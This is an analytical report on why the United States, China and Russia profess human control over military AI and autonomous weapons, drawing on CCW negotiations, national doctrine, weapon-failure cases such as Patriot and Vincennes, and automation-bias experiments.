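# Why states with rival political systems keep human control over military AI

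## What human control of military AI means and what rival states have said

Human control of military AI is the principle that people, rather than software, should decide when armed forces use force and against whom. Diplomats have argued for more than a decade about what this requires, mostly in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other arms. The United States, China and Russia all belong to the treaty. Their political systems have little in common and they distrust one another, yet each has said that people must stay in control of weapons that use AI.

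None of the three has accepted a treaty that would make this binding. The CCW's Seventh Review Conference ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, and the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) notes that states did not commit to binding rules. Russia had held up the agenda on the first day, and the United States had proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines, according to WUWM's *Killer robots* (2026). China supports a treaty in principle but wants states to agree first on what it would cover.

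One could conclude that the declarations are for show. Some of that is probably true. But a government also has reasons to keep people in control that have nothing to do with pleasing diplomats:

- A weapon may fail or act against its users' intent, and do its harm before anyone stops it (operational risk).
- Automated forces may start, widen or prolong a conflict against the wishes of the governments involved (strategic risk).
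- Officers want to decide when, where and against whom their units use force, and rulers want armed forces that obey them (commanders' control and political control).

A government can accept all of these reasons and still refuse a treaty, because they are reasons to control its own weapons. A state that trusts its own officers but distrusts its rivals' promises may well refuse to let other states write the rules. Strategic risk fits this pattern least well, because it depends on what both sides field. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021) found Chinese and American scholars worrying about the same strategic risk, combat too fast for people to follow. The Chinese writers called this a battlefield "singularity", and some Americans called it "hyperwar".

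### The basic terms

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. According to a guide to the talks by the Turkish broadcaster Anews, that person may not know exactly which target the weapon will strike, or when and where. A drone that a pilot steers and fires by radio is not an autonomous weapon, however advanced it is. An autonomous weapon also need not contain any AI. For example, a ship's gun can use simple fixed rules to fire at whatever its radar classes as an incoming missile.

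A decision-support system is software that analyses data and proposes targets or plans, but leaves the decision to a person. The Israeli news site ynet's *ברית מפתיעה* gives as examples the Pentagon's use of AI models to identify almost a thousand targets in operations against Iran and the Israeli army's target-generating software. It adds that a recommendation becomes hard to distinguish from an order to fire when people have only seconds to respond.

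Three phrases describe where the person stands in a given attack:

- Human in the loop: the system cannot attack until a person approves that attack.
- Human on the loop: the system attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it.
- Human out of the loop: the system attacks by itself and nobody can intervene in time.

These three terms describe a particular attack rather than a type of machine, since one drone can operate in all three ways in a single afternoon, depending on a software setting and whether the radio link holds. They also describe only the person's formal role. An officer who approves two hundred proposed targets in an hour is in the loop but may contribute very little, because people tend to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

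### One drone strike under two standards

Most campaigners and many governments call for "meaningful human control." The United States uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The two phrases sound very similar, so it helps to compare them by applying both to the same attack.

Suppose a brigade commander wants to destroy tanks that use a road twenty kilometres behind the front. Jamming will probably cut the radio link before a drone gets there, so the drone's crew loads software that recognises tanks in the camera image, limits the search to six kilometres of road, and sets the drone to ditch in a field after twenty minutes if it finds nothing. The link drops after takeoff. Some minutes later, with no human in the loop, the software matches a shape to a tank and the drone dives.

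Meaningful human control has no agreed definition, but most versions ask that people understand the weapon, limit it, and answer for its choice of targets and its use of force. Applied to this strike:

- The crew would need to know how the recognition software behaves in practice, including what it confuses with a tank. A combine harvester under a tarpaulin might be enough.
- The stretch of road and the twenty-minute timer count in the commander's favour. If it is harvest time and the road is full of farm traffic, they may not be enough.
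- Some officer must have known enough about the likely result that it is fair to hold that officer responsible. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), told WUWM that the commander remains accountable because nobody can hold a machine accountable.

Strict advocates of meaningful human control say someone must also look at the particular tank before the drone hits it, so for them the strike stops meeting that standard when the link drops. Others accept tight limits on place, time and type of target as a substitute. The ICRC's proposal, which Anews summarised after the conference, would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and would restrict the rest. It might allow a well-tested drone to target tanks on an empty road, but would prohibit the same drone if it were set to target soldiers.

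The American standard, set by the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, places most of the human judgment earlier. Before launch, the commander must judge that the attack is lawful and that the weapon suits the place and the enemy. The crew must have trained on the system, and engineers must have tested it under realistic conditions. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or ask an operator for further input. The directive does not require anyone to see the tank. American officials have explained in Geneva that "appropriate" sets no fixed level, since the right amount of human judgment varies with the weapon and the setting, and that judgment over the use of force does not mean manual control of the weapon. This strike can therefore pass the American test and fail a strict version of the other one, even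 if no one disputes the facts.

Both standards would condemn a cruder version, in which the crew sends out an untested drone with no boundary and no timer.

The difference in vocabulary also hinders talks between governments. Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) says Chinese experts have begun to define "meaningful human control", a term absent from American terminology. Experts from the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have met unofficially since 2019. They settled on two parallel lists of definitions, one by each side, and Brookings' *glossary of artificial intelligence terms* is the American list. According to the Modern Diplomacy article, there was no common glossary as of late 2025.

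### Telling the three kinds of government apart

This report compares elected government, party rule and personal rule. Political scientists usually distinguish them by who chooses the ruler, who can remove the ruler, and whom the army obeys. Barbara Geddes, whose work many later scholars build on, similarly classifies authoritarian regimes by who controls policy and access to high office.

Under an elected government, voters can remove officeholders through elections that the officeholders could lose. The armed forces answer to civilians with limited terms, a legislature approves funding, and courts can hear complaints. The United States is the example used here.

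Under party rule, a party fills the senior posts, and its leading bodies choose the ruler and can, at least in principle, replace him. China's army, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), belongs to the Communist Party rather than to the state, and political officers serve alongside its commanders.

Under personal rule, one leader controls appointments and policy, and no party or council can reliably overrule him. Most scholars classify Vladimir Putin's Russia as this type of system. Russia holds elections, but they do not give voters a real chance to remove him.

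The boundaries between types of political system are not sharp. China abolished its presidential term limit in 2018, and Xi Jinping has since dismissed many senior officers, so a fair number of specialists think China has moved some way from party rule towards personal rule. If China and Russia turn out to behave alike, this shift could be part of the reason.

### What the official texts leave open

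The American directive dates from 2012, and the Defense Department revised it in January 2023. It sets a standard of human judgment and conditions on design, testing and training for autonomous weapons, but it bans no category of weapon. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must review and approve most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before they enter service. Weapons that attack only targets an operator has picked are exempt from this review, as are some human-supervised systems that defend a base or vehicle against a sudden or massed attack. The deputy secretary can waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

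The 2023 wording may no longer be in force. In January 2026, department head Pete Hegseth ordered faster adoption of AI, and ynet reports that the Trump administration has told the Pentagon to update its guidance on military AI. An order to move faster could shorten the reviews without changing the standard of judgment, or it could change both. The American position described here is that of the 2023 text.

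China set out its position in a 2022 working paper for the CCW's expert group. The paper divides autonomous weapons into unacceptable ones, which states should prohibit, and acceptable ones, which they should regulate. An unacceptable weapon has five traits:

1. It is lethal.
2. It is fully autonomous, so that no person can intervene while it carries out its task.
3. Nobody can terminate it once it has started.
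4. Its effects are indiscriminate.
5. It evolves, learning from its surroundings in ways that go beyond what people expected.

Gerald Mako, a Cambridge researcher writing in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), stresses that the list is cumulative, meaning a weapon must have all five traits before the prohibition applies. The ban would therefore cover almost nothing an army would want to build. A drone that nobody can recall but that aims only at tanks lacks the fourth trait, and one with frozen software lacks the fifth. A weapon that killed indiscriminately would already break the existing laws of war, so it is hard to see what the ban adds. Mako reads the Chinese position as closer to supervision on the loop than to human approval of every attack. He notes that China kept the cumulative threshold unchanged through the 2025 sessions.

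His criticism is fair, but the other half of the working paper is surprisingly strict. Acceptable weapons must stay "always under human control", and people must be able to suspend them at any time. The tank-hunting drone does not literally meet that condition once its link drops, but it does not fall under the ban either. The Chinese text seems to leave its status unclear, and jamming makes this kind of attack common.

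Chinese delegates say they would negotiate a binding treaty "when conditions are ripe", which in practice means after states reach consensus on definitions and scope. China can therefore sincerely support a treaty while waiting indefinitely to negotiate one.

Russia's submissions to the expert group are the most permissive. They treat human control as an important limit on autonomous weapons but let each state decide what form it takes. In Russia's view, besides direct control by an operator, a state can exercise control by making the weapon more reliable, restricting its targets, area and time of operation, and building in a way to intervene or switch it off. In a 2022 paper, Russia allowed that either a human operator or a "higher-level control system" might intervene, and such a system could itself be automated. Russia's working definition of autonomous weapons also covers only unmanned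 systems, other than ordnance, that operate without any operator involvement. This excludes guided munitions and might exclude drones that destroy themselves in the attack.

Russia argues that existing humanitarian law is enough and that the CCW is the right place for any discussion. According to a United Nations transcript, its delegate told a General Assembly committee in autumn 2025 that Russia welcomed the expert group's work.

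Here is how three versions of the tank strike fare under each text:

| Version of the strike | US directive (2023) | China's working paper (2022) | Russia's submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves the tank before the drone dives (in the loop) | Permits it, without senior review | Permits it | Permit it |
| The drone attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it (on the loop) | Permits it, in most cases after senior review | Permits it if human involvement is "appropriate" | Permit it |
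| The link is down and nobody can stop the drone (out of the loop) | Permits it after senior review, within the commander's limits of time and area | Does not ban it unless the weapon has all five traits, but fails the demand that people can suspend it | Leave it to each state to decide whether limits on target, time and area are control enough |

All three governments can sincerely say they favour human control, because none of the texts defines it as requiring a person to approve each target.

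### The votes and the Review Conference

The General Assembly cannot impose a treaty, but its votes record states' positions. In 2023 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Russia voted against it and China abstained. The United Nations' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023) does not list the United States in either group.

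By 2025 the United States had joined Russia in opposing the UN General Assembly's resolution on autonomous weapons. The First Committee approved it on 6 November 2025 by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records the full Assembly's vote on 1 December as 164 in favour and 6 against, including the United States, Russia, Israel and North Korea, with China among the 7 abstentions. The library entry for the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) lists China and Russia as additional sponsors, but this does not fit how they voted and looks like a cataloguing error. The resolution only called on the CCW's members to work towards finishing the elements of an instrument "with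 a view to future negotiations".

The nearest thing to an official explanation for the hardening of the American position concerns a companion resolution on military AI in general, which the United States supported in 2024 and opposed in 2025. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the American delegation's fear of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". That objection is about who makes the rules, so the American vote on autonomous weapons should not be read as a rejection of human control. The same caution applies to the American and Russian votes that year against a resolution on AI in nuclear command. China and the United States had already agreed on human control over the use of nuclear weapons, and Breaking Defense (2025) published a proposal to extend that agreement to other nuclear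 powers.

In early September 2026 the CCW's expert group agreed on a text. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) put the number of supporting countries at 128 and called the text a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Three weeks later the Washington Post reported that the United States and Russia had forced the removal of a requirement that humans review targets selected by AI, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). ynet, citing the same report, adds that the two countries also removed demands for predictable and reliable operation and for ethical considerations, during about fifteen hours of closed-door editing. These claims about the removals all rely on the Post's account of a private meeting.

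If the account is right, the American delegation was being consistent. Directive 3000.09 never required a person to review each target, and the delegation would not accept such a duty from outside. Russia's position on the form of control has the same effect. The reported American objection to requiring predictable and reliable operation is harder to explain, since every military wants reliable weapons and the directive already requires testing. Perhaps the lawyers feared how a court or a rival might later use the words, but that is a guess.

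In October the First Committee voted again on autonomous weapons, with 163 states in support, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The ICRC describes the 2026 resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument, which goes further than the previous year's wording.

The Review Conference opened in Geneva the following month. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted a treaty within a year, and a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text was weakened. By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" appeared as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday the draft protocol became a "framework protocol", then a protocol again, then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements".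 At about two on Saturday morning the text was "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone by half past three. Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and some of his details come from corridor talk, including the story that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. Anews confirms the outcome, which is that the expert group will work through 2027 and 2028 and then recommend what legal form the instrument should take.

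The accounts differ on how much the United States and Russia acted together. Løvold says both gradually weakened the text. Diplomats who spoke to the Guardian accused the Russian delegation of stalling in bad faith but thought the Americans were looking for a statement everyone could accept, according to РБК-Україна's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, a Ukrainian summary of the newspaper's report. According to the same summary, the United States told the conference that Trump and Xi had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The summary also lists China among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one.

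China risked little by expressing openness to a treaty. The CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision, and Russia was already doing so. A state in China's position can get credit for supporting a treaty without ever having to sign it. China may also have been sincere, but there was no way to tell from the conference.

The votes and speeches also did not divide neatly by political system. According to the Ukrainian summary, South Korea, Japan, Britain, France, Germany and Turkey also opposed binding rules. Some elected governments led the push for a treaty, while others resisted it. Having a large arms industry and expecting to need autonomous weapons seems to predict reluctance at least as well as political system does.

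### What can reveal a motive

Establishing why a government said something is a separate task from establishing what it said. Four kinds of evidence bear on the reasons, and all of them have gaps.

Declarations are the easiest evidence to find, but they commit a state to the least. Diplomats write them for foreign audiences and can word them to exclude all of their own country's weapons from a ban, as the Chinese list of five traits does. A declaration may also fit several motives equally well. When Chinese delegates call for human control, they may fear accidental escalation, want to slow American programmes, or want to look responsible without giving anything up. Votes are no clearer, since a state can vote against a text because of the forum or the sponsor.

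Military doctrine and internal rules are somewhat better evidence. A state uses directives to instruct its own officers, and a government that imposes checks it does not believe in slows down its own military. But foreign governments also read the published versions, parts of the rules may be secret, and senior officials can waive the rules.

Weapons purchases rarely show how much human control a state intends to keep, because autonomy is mostly software added to drones, missiles and gun turrets that look the same from outside with or without it. A state that buys ten thousand drones may still require a person to approve every strike. In China's case, even the weapons' capabilities are hard to establish. Brookings (2020) surveyed Chinese weapons whose makers called them "autonomous" or "intelligentized" and warned that outsiders would find it difficult to judge how sophisticated they were.

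How armies use AI in practice can sometimes settle the matter, but public information often does not establish how far people were involved in a particular attack, as Anews points out. Even when the facts are clear, an army's motives may not be. It may keep an operator on every strike because it believes in human control, or only because its recognition software does not work yet, in which case it will remove the operator when the software improves.

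A state's stated reason is more believable when the state gives something up by acting on it, and when officials give their subordinates the same reason they give in Geneva. The second test is hard to apply to the PLA because its writers rarely criticise the party's policy or their own service's equipment directly. They often discuss a danger by describing foreign armed forces, usually American ones, and then draw lessons, or they phrase a complaint as encouragement. When an article urges officers to deepen their understanding of algorithms, the writer probably thinks that understanding is shallow, but the phrase could also be a slogan the editor expected. A passage on the risks of American autonomous weapons may be a veiled warning about Chinese ones, or it may only be about American weapons. Readers outside China have to judge each case, and they are likely to see worry about losing control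 if they expect it.

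## Operational risk: weapons that fail or act in ways nobody intended

Even a government that does not care about foreign civilians has reason to worry about weapons that fail or act against its intent, because its own soldiers are often closest to them.

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre 2016), a report for CNAS, divides control over a weapon into two abilities. The operator must be able to predict what the weapon will do where it will fight, including the conditions under which it will go wrong, and to correct it when it does something else. A weapon has failed once it does not behave as the operator intended, even if every part works as designed. For example, the tank-hunting drone has failed if it matches a combine harvester to its library of tank shapes and dives on it.

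### How much harm a failing weapon can do

Risk combines how likely a failure is with how much damage follows. Scharre calls the damage a weapon could do before a person corrects it its "damage potential", and he describes it in words. A simplified version in symbols is:

wrong attacks = r × t, up to a maximum of m

Here r is the number of wrong attacks per minute, t is the number of minutes until someone stops the weapon, and m is the number of munitions it carries. The total harm is the formula's result multiplied by the harm each attack does and by the number of weapons that have the same fault.

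A faulty drone with six missiles might make one wrong attack every five minutes. A supervisor who stops it after ten minutes limits it to two wrong attacks, but if nobody can contact it, it will make six, one with each missile. Fifty drones with the same fault and no radio link would make 300 wrong attacks.

Scharre compares four weapons that hunt enemy radars. All four could use the same sensor and the same recognition software, and so make the same mistake, but the damage would differ a lot:

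| Weapon | Who chooses the particular radar | Time in the air | Wrong targets before a person can step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM, a missile that homes in on radars | The crew, before launch | About four and a half minutes | One |
| Harpy, a munition that circles and searches | The weapon, within a wide area | More than two and a half hours | One for each Harpy already in the air |
| Radar-hunting drone that asks for approval (hypothetical) | A remote operator, each time | Hours | One |
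| Radar-hunting drone that does not ask (hypothetical) | The drone | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours | As many as it has missiles |

The Harpy is riskier than the HARM because it has more time and more ground in which to find the wrong target, even though its warhead is no bigger than it would need in any other role. The time limit and the six kilometres of road mattered so much in the tank strike for the same reason. They reduce the harm even when nobody can intervene.

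### One flaw in a hundred weapons

Identical weapons run the same software, so a flaw in one is probably a flaw in all of them. The average number of failures doesn't reflect this risk, because it can be the same whether the weapons fail one at a time or all at once.

Suppose an army sends out 100 drones, and each has a 1% chance of failing that day. If the failures are independent, the chance of exactly k failures is C(100, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(100−k), where C(100, k) is the number of ways to pick k drones out of 100. Suppose instead that the drones share one flaw, which has a 1% chance of disabling all of them that day and otherwise does nothing.

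| | Independent failures | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that nothing fails | 37% | 99% |
| Chance that ten or more fail | About 1 in 13 million | 1 in 100 |
| Chance that all 100 fail | Effectively zero | 1 in 100 |

Although the two fleets have the same expected number of failures, the first loses a drone now and then, which an army can plan for, while the second works perfectly on most days and then fails completely. After a month of daily use, there is about a 74% chance that the second fleet has never had a failure, so it will usually have the better record, and its owners will have little warning.

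Real fleets fall between these extremes, but shared failures happen. Scharre describes how eight American F-22 fighters on their first deployment to the Pacific crossed the international date line and all their onboard computers shut down. Testing had missed an error in how the software handled the change of date. The pilots nearly lost all eight aircraft.

Scharre accepts that software may make fewer mistakes than people, but he argues that thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake at the same moment. That seems right if soldiers observe the situation for themselves, but less clearly so if they all look at the output of the same program. If they habitually accepted that output, the soldiers who were supposed to catch the program's mistakes would all repeat them.

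### Why weapons do what nobody intended

Recognition software learns from examples and can do badly on scenes those examples did not cover, a weakness researchers call brittleness. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a targeting model that is trained on vehicles in forests and then misidentifies vehicles in a desert. The paper also describes a less obvious problem, in which engineers may train a model on many landscapes but test and adjust it only in temperate Europe. The repeated adjustments fit the model to Europe, and its performance elsewhere gets worse without anyone noticing. A model's performance can also drift after it enters service, as conditions diverge from those in its training data.

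The mistakes of such software are hard to predict because they can differ from the ones people make. Scharre cites an experiment in which Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune showed image-recognition networks pictures that look to people like static or wavy lines. The networks labelled them as animals and objects with more than 99.6% confidence. Image recognition has improved greatly in the more than ten years since that experiment, but an operator still cannot predict a network's mistakes by asking what a person would get wrong.

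Ordinary programming errors add to the risk. Scharre quotes an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per thousand lines of code, which rigorous testing has in some cases cut to 0.1 to 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines of code, which even at the lower rate would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors. Most would never cause a failure, but nobody knows in advance which ones will.

An enemy makes all of this worse by looking for the flaws. It can break into the software, feed the sensors false data (spoofing), or study what the weapon reliably does and exploit it, which Scharre calls behavioural hacking. Against the tank-hunting drone, behavioural hacking could be as simple as parking plywood tanks next to a hospital. A shared flaw with a 1% chance of appearing by accident may be far more likely to appear on a day the enemy has chosen, and it will then appear in the whole fleet.

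Some accidents have no single cause that anyone could have fixed. The sociologist Charles Perrow called them normal accidents because they are a normal product of certain systems, even if they are rare. He thought they happen because a system is both complex, so that parts with no obvious connection affect one another, and tightly coupled, so that one failure leads to the next before people can work out what is going on.

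Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, which Scharre retells. Moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps came on, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown it. A pressure valve then opened as designed but stuck open, and its warning light failed. All this took thirteen seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and twenty minutes to find the open one, and some of what they did meanwhile made things worse.

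Perrow's theory predicts that accidents will happen eventually but not how often, which a government needs to know to set policy. Air travel, for example, is complex and tightly coupled but very safe. Military systems are probably less safe than airlines because they rarely operate under real conditions before a war, and because an enemy is trying to break them.

### The argument for keeping a person

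Operational risk becomes a reason for human control through three premises:

1. Testing cannot remove every failure.
2. A person can catch some of the failures that remain, or can stop the weapon after the first one.
3. Catching them is worth the delay and the other costs of involving a person.

All three have to hold, and they are not equally strong.

The first premise is well supported for complicated weapons. Scharre quotes the office of the US Air Force's chief scientist, which concluded that autonomous software has "too many possible states" for engineers to test each one. The space shuttle is a counterexample, because NASA cleared its flight software of known errors. But that software had about 500,000 lines, and teams of engineers went through it by hand. The argument may therefore not apply to a simple weapon in a narrow role. A ship's gun that fires at anything fast and incoming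 over open sea is much easier to test than a drone that must tell tanks from tractors.

In its Geneva submissions, Russia counts making a weapon more reliable as one way of exercising control over it. That position would be reasonable if weapons could be made reliable enough, but an army cannot easily tell when they are, because a fleet with a rare shared flaw looks extremely reliable until the flaw appears.

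### Patriot and Vincennes

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that uses radar and software to track aircraft and missiles and launch interceptors at them. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, it shot down two friendly aircraft in ten days, killing three airmen. Both cases count against the second premise.

On 24 March a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. A separate system that lets friendly aircraft identify themselves should have caught the error, but it failed, as it had in many exercises before the war. The battery was in a mode that required a person's approval to fire. The operator accepted the classification and approved the launch. An Army investigation later criticised a culture of "trusting the system without question."

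In the second case, on 2 April, a battery reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of interference between radars. After the Tornado's loss, the Army had kept its batteries on standby so that they could not fire by themselves. The operator brought the system to "ready" to prepare for an engagement. But the battery was set to fire automatically, and the operator either did not know this or had forgotten, so bringing it to ready amounted to an order to fire. The interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18. Army investigators never established why it hit that aircraft.

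The operator did not stop the launch in either case. Scharre describes people as being in the loop both times, but by the definitions used here, that is true only of the Tornado. The F/A-18 was an on-the-loop failure, because the battery fired without anyone approving that shot.

Scharre still thinks the operators made a large difference. They halted their batteries once they saw that something was wrong, which kept two errors from becoming many more. A fully automatic Patriot with the same faults could have kept shooting at friendly aircraft until it ran out of missiles. This is plausible because coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties over and around some sixty batteries, which gave the Tornado error many chances to recur. The day after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the radar and destroyed it. But we can only guess how many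 aircraft the operators saved.

The Patriot record is better evidence for being able to switch a system off after the first disaster than for asking an operator to approve each shot. The operator who approved the shot at the Tornado had seconds to decide and probably little information beyond an incorrect display, while the officers who put the batteries on standby had a wreck, a report and some time to consider them.

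The two shootdowns made up 18% of the Patriot's eleven engagements in that war, which is a terrible rate and the one pilots cared about. They were extremely rare as a share of the millions of times a battery observed a friendly aircraft.

The USS Vincennes is the opposite case. In July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, this American cruiser shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner with 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it with their own mistaken judgment. Summaries of the Navy's inquiry usually make the narrower claim that the system recorded the aircraft as climbing while men in the control room reported that it was descending. In either version, the system had the better information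 and the crew overrode or misread it.

So a person in the loop can pass on a machine's error, as with the Tornado, or add an error the machine did not make, as on the Vincennes. Neither case refutes the second premise, which says only that people catch some failures, as an American crew did during the 1999 air campaign over Kosovo. The crew was steering a bomb by video towards a suspected radar in Serbia. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture sharpened to show what looked like a church steeple, and with three seconds left the weapons officer steered the bomb into an empty field. The recording later showed a church and no identifiable radar.

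Unlike the Patriot operator, that officer had a view of the target that did not depend on the judgment he was checking.

### Experiments on people who take advice from machines

Anecdotes cannot show how often people catch errors. Experiments can give some indication, but the largest ones tested members of the public on a screen, in conditions very different from combat.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested roughly 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, Sweden, Japan, South Korea and Australia. The Russian and Chinese samples included only urban adults. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each one belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with parts of the aircraft hidden and seven or ten seconds to answer.

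In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether the advice was right. They measured how often participants changed their answers.

Participants switched in about 23% of the rounds in which they got advice. The main finding was that switching varied with how much people already knew about AI. The estimated chance of switching after advice from the algorithm was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with moderate background, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate what they know. People who know nothing about AI are wary of it, those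 who know a little trust it too much, and those who know a lot are choosier.

The pattern is suggestive but calls for caution. Switching was not always an error, because the advice was often right. Participants also did little better than chance on the five practice pictures, averaging 2.65 correct when guessing would average 2.5. Someone who is more or less guessing should probably listen to a well-tested algorithm. There is also little data at the top of the scale, since only 25 of about 9,000 people answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

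The main results also pool the nine countries, so they do not show whether Chinese or Russian participants trusted machines more than Americans did. However, they suggest that the tendency is not limited to one country's soldiers.

Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the algorithm's advice against the picture, the results were:

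| | West Point cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer to follow wrong advice from the AI | 3.9% of trials | 9.0% of trials |
| Did not take up correct advice from the AI | 44.4% of trials | 45.1% of trials |

The top row shows automation bias, which was much lower among the cadets. The percentages look low because they are shares of all trials, including those where the advice was right. In a statistical model restricted to trials with wrong advice, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. The cadets had also done better in practice, getting 77% of the pictures right compared with the public's 52%, but the difference in automation bias remained after the researchers accounted for each person's practice performance.

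The cadets also paid attention to testing. They switched in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was supposedly well tested and in 4.6% when it was not. For the public the two figures were almost the same, at 11.7% and 11.4%.

The bottom row is supposed to measure algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good. Kahn and colleagues conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups, and that whatever protects cadets from one does not protect them from the other. These conclusions may be wrong. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But if 236 cadets each did five easier rounds, with an AI adviser in about 44% of them, there would be about 520 easier trials with an AI adviser, and the paper reports 516. The public's numbers match in the same way. So the count seems to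 include every easier trial with an AI adviser, even those where the person had already answered correctly and had no reason to switch. If so, the bottom row is a very poor measure of aversion. The finding about automation bias is safer, since nobody can switch to a wrong answer they have already given.

This encouraging result has limits. The cadets were volunteers who faced no danger and had only a small course bonus at stake. The experiment could detect people following bad advice, but not the other form of automation bias, in which people fail to act because the machine did not alert them. West Point also selects its students, and the public had three years of exposure to AI between the two surveys, so the study cannot show that training caused the difference, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge.

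### What training and design can repair

The Army corrected the Patriot's known faults after 2003 and now trains operators on scenarios like the ones that went wrong. These changes protect less against the next combination of faults than against known mistakes because, by Perrow's reasoning, nobody will have rehearsed that combination.

More generally, design can help if it gives users something to check. Kahn and colleagues, reviewing other research, report that the most effective designs make users engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Adding explanations doesn't reliably help, because explanations that are too simple or take too much effort can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

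The American C-RAM system, which shoots down rockets and mortar shells aimed at bases, divides the work sensibly between software and a person. The software tracks friendly aircraft and draws a zone around each one into which the gun will not fire, which it does better than people can. The person doesn't aim the gun, but confirms that the target is a rocket or a shell and that the sky is clear, then presses a button to authorise the shot. Both checks have to fail before the gun hits a friendly aircraft.

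As software improves, the person checking it is likely to get worse at checking, and neither training nor design seems able to remove this problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were consistently accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. It is difficult to stay alert when the machine has been right hundreds of times in a row.

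### When a check is worth the delay

The third premise depends on costs, and it helps to write them down. Let e be the share of the machine's proposals that are wrong, c the share of wrong proposals that the person catches, and a the share of right proposals that the person mistakenly rejects. Let H be the harm from a wrong attack, M the cost of missing a real target, and D the cost of delay per proposal. Approval of each target is worth having if:

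e × c × H > (1 − e) × a × M + D

Suppose 5% of 1,000 proposed attacks are wrong, and a reviewer catches 60% of the wrong ones but also rejects 10% of the right ones. The review prevents 30 wrong attacks and blocks 95 right ones. Ignoring delay, it is worthwhile if a wrong attack is at least 3.2 times as bad as a missed target. Most armies would probably accept this trade-off if the wrong targets were their own aircraft.

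If the software improves until only 1% of its proposals are wrong, and the reviewer becomes complacent and catches only 30% of those, the army avoids three wrong attacks and loses 99 good ones. Individual approval is then worthwhile only if a wrong attack is at least 33 times as bad as a missed target. It therefore becomes harder to defend on these grounds as the software improves.

Missile defence is an extreme case even with poor software. A missile that gets through may sink the ship, and a delay of a few seconds may use up all the time available to respond, so M and D are both very large. This explains why the American directive exempts some human-supervised defensive systems from senior review, and why armies that otherwise insist on approval let such systems fire by themselves.

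However, the formula treats each proposal as an independent risk, so it leaves out the worst outcome, in which a whole fleet fails in the same way. A person who notices the problem after three bad attacks and shuts the fleet down may prevent three hundred more. They can do this even if they are mediocre at judging individual targets and nobody approves each one, as long as they are paying attention, have the authority to stop the attacks, and have a working radio link or a timer.

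Operational risk is therefore a stronger reason to keep the ability to stop a weapon than to require a human in the loop for every attack. This fits the three governments' texts fairly well, since they rely on limits or a means of stopping the weapon rather than on approval of each target.

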